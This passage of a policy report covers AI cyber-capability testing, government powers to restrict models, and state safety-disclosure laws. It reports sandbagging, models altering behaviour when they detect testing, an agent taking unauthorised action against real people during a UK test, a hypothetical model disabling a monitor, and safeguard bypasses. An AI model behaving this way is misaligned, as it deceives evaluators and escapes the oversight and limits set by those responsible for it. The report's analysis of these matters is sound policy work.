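| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. All 12 runs together cost perhaps $2,000, so building a test that is hard enough to be useful is more expensive than running it.

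Several conditions made the models' task easier. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the testers had turned off some Windows defences that did not work well in the simulation, and that the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

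The most important problem was that a set-up mistake let the models reach internal systems from the start, when UK AISI had meant them to get past the outer machines first. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute plans to correct this and to test models from both outside and inside the network. Until it does, the result is good evidence of what the models can do once inside the network, but not of whether they could get in. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is probably still valid, since that model presumably had the same advantage and failed every time.

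Lack of internet access also limited the models, and UK AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve their results. It therefore describes these results as a minimum.

The models' progress since spring is easier to see on The Last Ones, an older range with about 20 machines and a known attack path of 32 steps. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By July, the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

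### Two Chinese models

CAISSI's report on GLM-5.2 compared the model with American ones on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. The centre concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

One of the hacking tests was ExploitBench, which gives models 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and records how far they get in turning each flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

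The report also checked a claim by GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, that the model's coding ability fell between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, and the centre judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. A private test is useful because no model can have learned the answers from its training data.

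GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks they gave it without stating a malicious purpose. A government that had run only the malicious requests would have thought the model's safeguards were much stronger than they were.

Britain and the United States jointly tested the next major Chinese model, Kimi K3. Moonshot AI released it on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published their assessment on July 23. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but produced no complete attack for any of the 41 flaws, while the best models produced complete attacks for 20 on average. It finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average.

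The testers called these results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. The joint assessment also gave GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% in the report CAISSI had released the week before. The gap is well beyond the stated margin of error of 0.9 points, which suggests that details of the set-up or scoring can affect scores more than chance does.

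### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can break into that network. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too few tokens or faulty software. It may also have failed by chance, or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Statistics can deal with the bad luck. Suppose a model fails in all of 20 independent runs. If its true chance of success in each run is p, the chance of 20 straight failures is (1 − p)^20. The highest value of p that testers cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

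(1 − p)^20 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So the model might still succeed in up to about 14% of runs. That is far from safe if attempts are cheap. At that rate and $168 a run, an attacker would spend about $1,200 on average to succeed once. Testers would need to see the model fail about 300 times in a row to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

The same arithmetic makes a run of successes quite informative. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts imply, at the same level of confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the test conditions. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

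The 14% accounts only for chance variation between runs with the same set-up. It does not show how the model would perform with better prompts or tools, because a flaw in the set-up could make all 20 runs fail. Running the test another hundred times would make the result look more certain without correcting the flaw.

A failed test result can go out of date within a month, as happened with Mythos Preview. In April the model could not complete Cooling Tower, a UK AISI range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The institute cautioned against reading much into this because the model had got stuck on the ordinary office computers and never properly reached the industrial part. The next month AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, up from 3. The improvement on The Last Ones could be partly luck, because two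 equally capable models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The April test had left open whether Mythos Preview could complete the industrial attack, and the newer checkpoint's three successes showed that it could.

OpenAI's policy partly accounts for this asymmetry. It rates a model "Critical" for hacking if, among other things, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that level based on its early tests. This sensibly places the burden of proof on showing that a model lacks the capability, though a company still has to decide how much testing is enough to show that.

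The asymmetry is reversed for safeguards and good behaviour. One successful bypass proves that a safeguard can fail, but a model that behaves well throughout a test might still misbehave afterwards. According to the UK government, UK AISI found in its first Frontier AI Trends Report that the time its experts needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between generations, from minutes to several hours. The experts still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

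### Time, realism and secrecy

Testers often get very little time. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI released the model in mid-November. Testers can run many copies at once, but they need to study one attempt before designing a better one. At GPT-6 Astra's median pace, two attempts in a row would take most of four days. A short window therefore limits elicitation more than it limits the number of runs. It also leaves little time to find mistakes like the one in Zero Energy, which UK AISI's own review had missed.

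Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on a December post by OpenAI, describes how more capable models detect signs of an artificial setting and adjust their behaviour to what the developers appear to expect. OpenAI wants more realistic tests, combined with monitoring in real use and AI "auditors" that search for bad behaviour. The problem affects tests of honesty and obedience most. A successful attack is harder to fake, although a model could hide an ability by deliberately failing.

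Realistic tests can themselves be dangerous. UK AISI used to give some models access to the live internet, as a real attacker would have. In July 2026 it ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Staff contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and starting to monitor runs live. Zero Energy ran offline, which was safer but less like a real attack.

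The simulations are harder to attack than real targets in some ways and easier in others. Unlike most organisations, Zero Energy had no employees to trick and no cloud services. It also had no neglected old machines, which are often the easiest way into a real company. The lack of a security team matters more than these differences, because Zero Energy tested whether the models could get through the defences but not whether anyone would have caught them.

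A test before release also misses what happens inside the company. According to Inc. Russia, UK AISI's leaders warned in a letter to the prime minister, published on November 30, that developers increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. The letter cites Anthropic's figures showing that Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. By the time an outside tester sees a model, it may already have helped to build the next one. If someone steals a model during those months, or it causes damage inside the company, a test just before release comes too late.

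### What a government can conclude

A government can conclude from Zero Energy that two models can reliably take over a small, well-secured network for a few hundred dollars if their safeguards are off, they already have a foothold inside, and nobody is monitoring the network. This ability is also new, because an OpenAI model from July failed the same test.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test results were not proof that the models could break into any organisation, nor evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. That judgement relies on the NCSC's knowledge of how poorly many real networks are protected,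 which the test could not supply.

A government can also use a test result to estimate how long it has to prepare. Haigh cited UK AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, and expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. The NCSC therefore advised organisations to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to fix flaws in internet-facing systems within hours.

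Some important questions require methods other than testing. UK AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, which would take trials comparing people working with and without the models. To find out whether criminals are already using such abilities, a government needs reports from victims and from the companies whose models the criminals use. To learn about models that companies keep internal, it has to ask the developers, perhaps through the quarterly surveys that Frazier and Rozenshtein propose, and it would need a way to check their answers.

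## Legal powers to delay, restrict or withdraw a model

A government that finds a dangerous ability in a model needs legal power to act on it. The mildest power lets officials demand information from a developer, and a somewhat stronger one lets them require tests. They may also be able to delay a release or attach conditions to it, such as limiting access to approved customers. The strongest power lets them order a company to withdraw a model that people already use.

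| Power | US federal government | European Commission | UK government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Under general laws | Yes | Under general laws |
| Require tests | No | Can run its own evaluations | No |
| Attach conditions | By agreement or through export licences | Can require developers to reduce risks | By agreement |
| Delay a release | By agreement | No approval stage, but can restrict availability | By agreement |
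| Order a withdrawal | Through export controls, on disputed grounds | Yes | No power designed for AI models |

General laws give American officials some power over AI companies even without a federal AI statute. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several leading AI companies. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), expects the agency to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to obtain information, but President Trump had not invoked it by July, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

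Britain has the fewest powers of the three. In 2024 its government promised legal requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but UK AISI still tests only what companies agree to show it. Britain's data protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data. Italy's regulator used a similar power in March 2023, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks.

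### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026. It told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set the threshold on their classified hacking test above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models exceed it after consulting officials including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The order does not mention CAISI.

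The definition does not depend on training compute or on any danger other than hacking. It would not cover a model that gave expert advice on pathogens but was mediocre at breaking into computers.

The order also called for a voluntary framework by August 1. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, give officials access to it, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. Officials get access for up to 30 days, cut from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as the 30 days before public release. The public could wait considerably longer, because the order doesn't limit how long the partners have the model to themselves.

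The order does not explain what happens if officials find something alarming. It gives them no power to demand a fix or a delay, and it states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, another legal website, points out that the president could not have created such a requirement without authority from a statute.

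That disclaimer protects companies less than it seems to. It states only that one section of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing, although a White House official later told Axios that the order bars such licensing. It does not affect powers under other laws, and the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

The administration finished the framework in early August and gave it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). According to leaked details reported in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the government will keep the models in high-security environments and log who opens them, and officials from several agencies will take part in each review. The framework does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). This excludes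 the strongest Chinese models, though their developers were unlikely to volunteer them anyway.

In October it was still unclear whether the framework lets companies share unreleased models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare). The framework evidently does not completely prohibit this, since UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

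Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much older power. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get an export licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

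Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The Commerce letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

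Using Amazon's method, Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, had written code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic later tried to reproduce the finding. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the Commerce letter did not affect.

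Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. The comparison is good evidence that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It does not rule out the more serious possibility that someone could develop a small bypass into a general one. Testers spent thousands of hours looking for a general bypass before release without finding one, though Anthropic thinks someone eventually will.

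Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department has fairly regularly sent such letters to American companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Applying one to an online service was new, and *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains why the law fits such a service badly.

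The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. But the restriction covered foreigners from every country, and the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

A more basic question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A company can "export" technology without sending it abroad, by releasing it to a foreigner in the United States. But Fable 5's users send questions and receive answers without seeing the model's weights or source code. Commerce has treated cloud computing, which works similarly, as a service outside the export rules. Commerce has a stronger case that Anthropic is exporting technology when its foreign employees work directly with the weights.

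Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay objects that the rules for ordinary software do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from the program to its source code.

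A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the export control list, which might have given the Commerce Department a clearer legal basis for restricting models. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

**Who decided.** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter. His export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessing models was CAISI's job. This is hard to reconcile with Transformer's report that the centre's tests had little influence. An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to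 cooperate.

Anthropic could have applied for a licence, but Commerce had published no criteria for granting one. Going to court would also have been difficult. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic could still have argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it chose to comply and negotiate. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

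Congress didn't get a quick explanation either. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans, including Obernolte, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested competing models by the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access.

Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless programming requests more often. The weakness of the old safeguards had prompted the withdrawal, but according to Anthropic, CAISSI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

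To get its models back, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and restrict Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. Commerce thus set conditions on a model's release by using a power to withdraw it, though no federal law lets it set such conditions directly.

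### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The offices cited security concerns but apparently no law. OpenAI had tested the model and rated it below the company's own "Critical" level for hacking.

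OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 about 20 companies received the model. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each of them. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI described them more mildly, as partners whose names it had shared with the government. It objected to making the process permanent, arguing that limited access keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and cyber defenders.

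CAISSI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had given OpenAI a "green light", but a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted".

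OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal against. Legally it could have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

### Does this amount to licensing?

Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He made the case at length in August, in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created such a system, but argues that the government now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. In his view, the action against Anthropic also serves as a threat to everyone else.

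Under a licensing system, a company needs official permission and faces a penalty for going ahead without it. Anthropic was in that position with respect to foreign users from June 12 to June 30. Lutnick wrote afterwards that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

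OpenAI's case depends on whether it could realistically have refused. The best evidence that it could not is Kessler's answer at the July hearing, when a congressman asked how the government would get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June order. His answer indicates that the nominally voluntary scheme is at least partly compulsory.

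Some evidence also goes against Conner's description. The framework does not cover open models, so a developer can avoid it by publishing a model's weights. In September the administration signed a voluntary safety accord with technology companies, and Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". No company appears to have released a covered model against the government's wishes, so nobody knows whether officials would carry out the threat, or whether a court would let them.

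Conner is right about the summer, but his argument relies mostly on events in June and July, so it is less certain that the system has worked the same way since August. The framework's text might settle the matter, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished in September. In November, officials refused to release documents about it.

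Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* is harsher, arguing that the administration created the worst kind of licensing, arbitrary and applied after release. Under an ordinary licensing system, Anthropic would have known in advance what standard Fable 5 had to meet. Such a system would also have delayed the launch, whereas the withdrawal cut off customers who already depended on the model.

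### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models. The Commission exercises these powers through the AI Office, and they became enforceable on August 2, 2026. Developers do not need approval before releasing a model, but they must notify the Commission when a model crosses the compute threshold for systemic risk.

The Commission usually starts by using Article 91 to require a developer to hand over its technical documentation and anything else needed to check compliance. If that is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through its ordinary interface or other technical means, including source code. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

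Article 93 lets the Commission respond to the results by asking a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. Only the request to reduce a risk requires a serious concern. The article requires only that a recall be "necessary and appropriate", although EU law also expects it to be proportionate.

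EU law gives a developer more protection than Anthropic had. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides, although the Commission can shorten this in urgent cases. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding, and can challenge a decision in the EU's courts.

The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, in a package called the digital omnibus. The amendments would postpone rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but would not change the powers over general-purpose models or the date those powers start. They would also put the AI Office in charge of supervising many products that companies build on their own models. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission's powers are easiest to use against newer ones.

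The Commission does not appear to have ordered a developer to restrict or recall a model. It may have used its milder powers without the public knowing, since a request for documents need not become public.

A developer no longer controls a model once its weights are public, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A European or American withdrawal order could then only stop the developer from distributing further copies.

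### Speed and due process

The informal American approach is fast. Commerce acted three days after Fable 5's release, without waiting for a new law or even the government's own framework. It could also relax the restrictions in stages as the company fixed the problem. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the June order, argues that the framework will help the government learn of new abilities earlier and give it a better chance to protect critical infrastructure. A temporary restriction can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be small, because a few weeks' delay does less harm than a serious attack.

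The same speed makes mistakes more likely and harder to correct. Other departments did not formally review the June decision, and the government gave Anthropic no written explanation of its evidence before the company had to comply. A hospital or bank that had built a service on Fable 5 got no warning. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler did not accept that more regulation would improve national security.

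Informal power also leaves room for favouritism. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the two were still in court when Commerce acted. There is no proof that the dispute affected the decision, but without published criteria the government cannot easily show that it treated Anthropic as it would have treated any other company. Conner worries that a president could use the same discretion to hold back a favoured company's competitor, or to give one political party early access to a model before an election.

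Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the NSA's test questions would let developers train models to pass and could show attackers what the government worries about. Semafor's more charitable explanation for the rest is that the government has few settled methods to disclose. Even so, officials could publish the decision-makers' names, their deadlines and a way to appeal without revealing the test questions.

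Such protections may be legally necessary. American courts generally require a system for licensing speech to have clear standards, quick decisions and judicial review. Whether a model's answers count as protected speech is unsettled, but the Legion Legaltech lawsuit already makes the related argument that Fable 5's outputs are informational materials.

Conner proposes that Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and based on technical facts. Its support has some credibility because the government had just shut the company down, though Anthropic would also benefit if the same rules bound its competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission's chairman,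 has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep smaller rivals out.

A statute could let officials stop a release immediately, require them to give the company written reasons within a day or two, and end the restriction after a few weeks unless a judge extended it. Officials could have acted just as quickly on June 12 under such a law, but they would have had to show Anthropic and a judge what Fable 5 could do that other models could not.

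## Laws that make developers publish safety plans and test results

California, New York and Illinois have laws that require developers of frontier models to publish and follow a document describing how they manage the most serious risks. None of these laws lets an official block a model because it looks dangerous. The European Union asks for similar documents, but its regulator receives the full versions.

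The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the first of these laws and took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires every large frontier developer to post a safety framework on its website. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects model weights from theft and how it uses outside testers. The company decides what the framework says on each subject. No state official approves the framework, and the law sets no minimum standard of safety.

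A large developer that breaks its own framework after publishing it violates state law, and the attorney general can sue it. The attorney general can also sue a large developer that fails to publish the required documents or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* points out that much of the law codifies what the major companies already said they did. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, but they could drop or rewrite those plans without telling anyone. Under the law, a large developer that materially changes its framework now has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change.

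The law covers a narrow set of dangers, which it calls catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The last condition appears to exclude a cyberattack that a human hacker directs step by step with a model's help. This is one of the more likely ways for criminals to use the abilities that UK AISI measured this year.

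### If-then commitments

Most safety frameworks are built around "if-then" commitments, in which the company promises to apply a stated safeguard before going further if a model reaches a stated ability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels for each kind of danger. OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches "High", and if the model reaches "Critical", it also needs them during development.

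Under this approach, a company has to decide in advance how it would recognise a danger, but it does not have to predict when the danger will arrive. It can make this decision before it has a finished product that customers want.

The commitment is useful to outsiders only if they can tell whether the "if" has happened. Here are two invented rules about biological weapons:

- If the model materially increases biological risk, we will apply appropriate safeguards.
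- If biology students using the model complete twice as many steps of our planning test as students using a search engine, we will not release it until our filter blocks 99% of a fixed set of dangerous requests.

A company could hardly break the first rule, since it decides what "materially" and "appropriate" mean. An outsider with the test results could check whether the company followed the second. Both rules are probably lawful in California, because SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" thresholds and safeguards.

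Even the second rule depends on the quality of the test. A company that tests a model's abilities poorly may wrongly conclude that the model is below the threshold. Some frameworks also have an escape clause. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### A release under SB 53

Suppose a company called Halden had $600 million in revenue in 2025. In February 2026 it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier developer before the model exists. It counts as a large frontier developer because its revenue in the previous calendar year was over $500 million. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a small subsidiary of a big company would also qualify. Halden has to publish a framework, with no grace period.

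By June, Halden is using the model internally to write software. It has not yet legally "deployed" the model, because no outsider can use it, and lending a copy to UK AISI for testing would not count as deployment either. Halden therefore does not have to publish a report on the model, but its framework must cover internal use, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight.

Halden must also send California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if Halden tells the office in writing. The law does not specify what a summary must contain. If Halden's staff found that the model had switched off a monitoring program in 2 of 400 trials, Halden could describe those trials in detail or write a paragraph explaining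 that it considers the risk low.

The office must restrict the summary to staff who need to see it, and journalists cannot get it through a public records request. SB 53 does not require the office to evaluate the summary or respond to it. The law expressly allows officials to pass incident reports and employees' complaints to other agencies, but it has no such provision for these summaries, so it is unclear whether the office could share one with the federal government's testers.

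Halden releases the model in September. On or before that day, it must publish a transparency report that gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. As a large developer, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how outside testers were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can include all this in the "system card" that developers commonly publish with a new model.

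Halden may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published. It must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. There is no waiting period, so it can publish the report and launch the model at the same time.

In November, new tests show that the model has reached the biology threshold in Halden's framework. If Halden ignores the safeguard it promised, the attorney general can sue. But Halden can also change the rule in its framework and has 30 days to publish the change, during which the public could be reading a version the company no longer follows.

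Under SB 53, a company with $400 million in revenue would have to publish the basic facts about its model, but not a framework or risk summaries. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, although the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

### The four sets of rules compared

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the State Senate's *S. 8828*. SB 315 is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary and gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The table leaves out incident reports, which developers also send to governments.

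| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What is published | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model | Same, but the framework must go into detail | Same as California, with machine-readable risk summaries | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
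| What goes to government in confidence | Summaries of risk from internal use | Same | Same | Full framework and a full report on each model |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework from January 1, 2028 | AI Act duties from August 2025, enforceable from August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general, with the state emergency agency | European Commission, through the AI Office |

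The state laws share most of their wording. New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*), and Illinois copied many of the same passages.

The state laws also differ in a few other ways that matter. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the state's new office can also write rules. The office may therefore be able to define what counts as detail. It must approve any change to the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries, and it can share the summaries with other government bodies. In New York and Illinois, large developers must register with the state, identify their major owners and pay the cost of administering the law. Illinois will also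 require yearly independent audits from 2028.

The European rules go further than California's because the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that faithfully follows its own safety framework could still break the law if the framework is weak. European officials also see the full documents, while California's attorney general starts with the same redacted version as the public.

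A developer can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, but it must then show the Commission that it complies in another way. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares the two systems and cautions that governments still disagree about key definitions and scope, as the different compute thresholds show.

### The first year of SB 53

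There is little official evidence so far about how well SB 53 works. California's first yearly summaries of incident reports and employees' complaints are due on January 1, 2027. The Department of Technology's recommendations on which developers the law should cover are due the same day. The attorney general does not appear to have sued any developer under the law.

In the best-known allegation, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for hacking ability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against models with that rating pursuing goals their developer did not intend. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only for models that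 could also work independently for long periods.

No court has decided the dispute, so it is unclear who was right. SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements but not failures to follow a framework, so a case would probably depend on what the disputed passage meant. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both the rule and the rating. But OpenAI also wrote the rule, and could resolve the ambiguity in its own favour by rewriting the passage.

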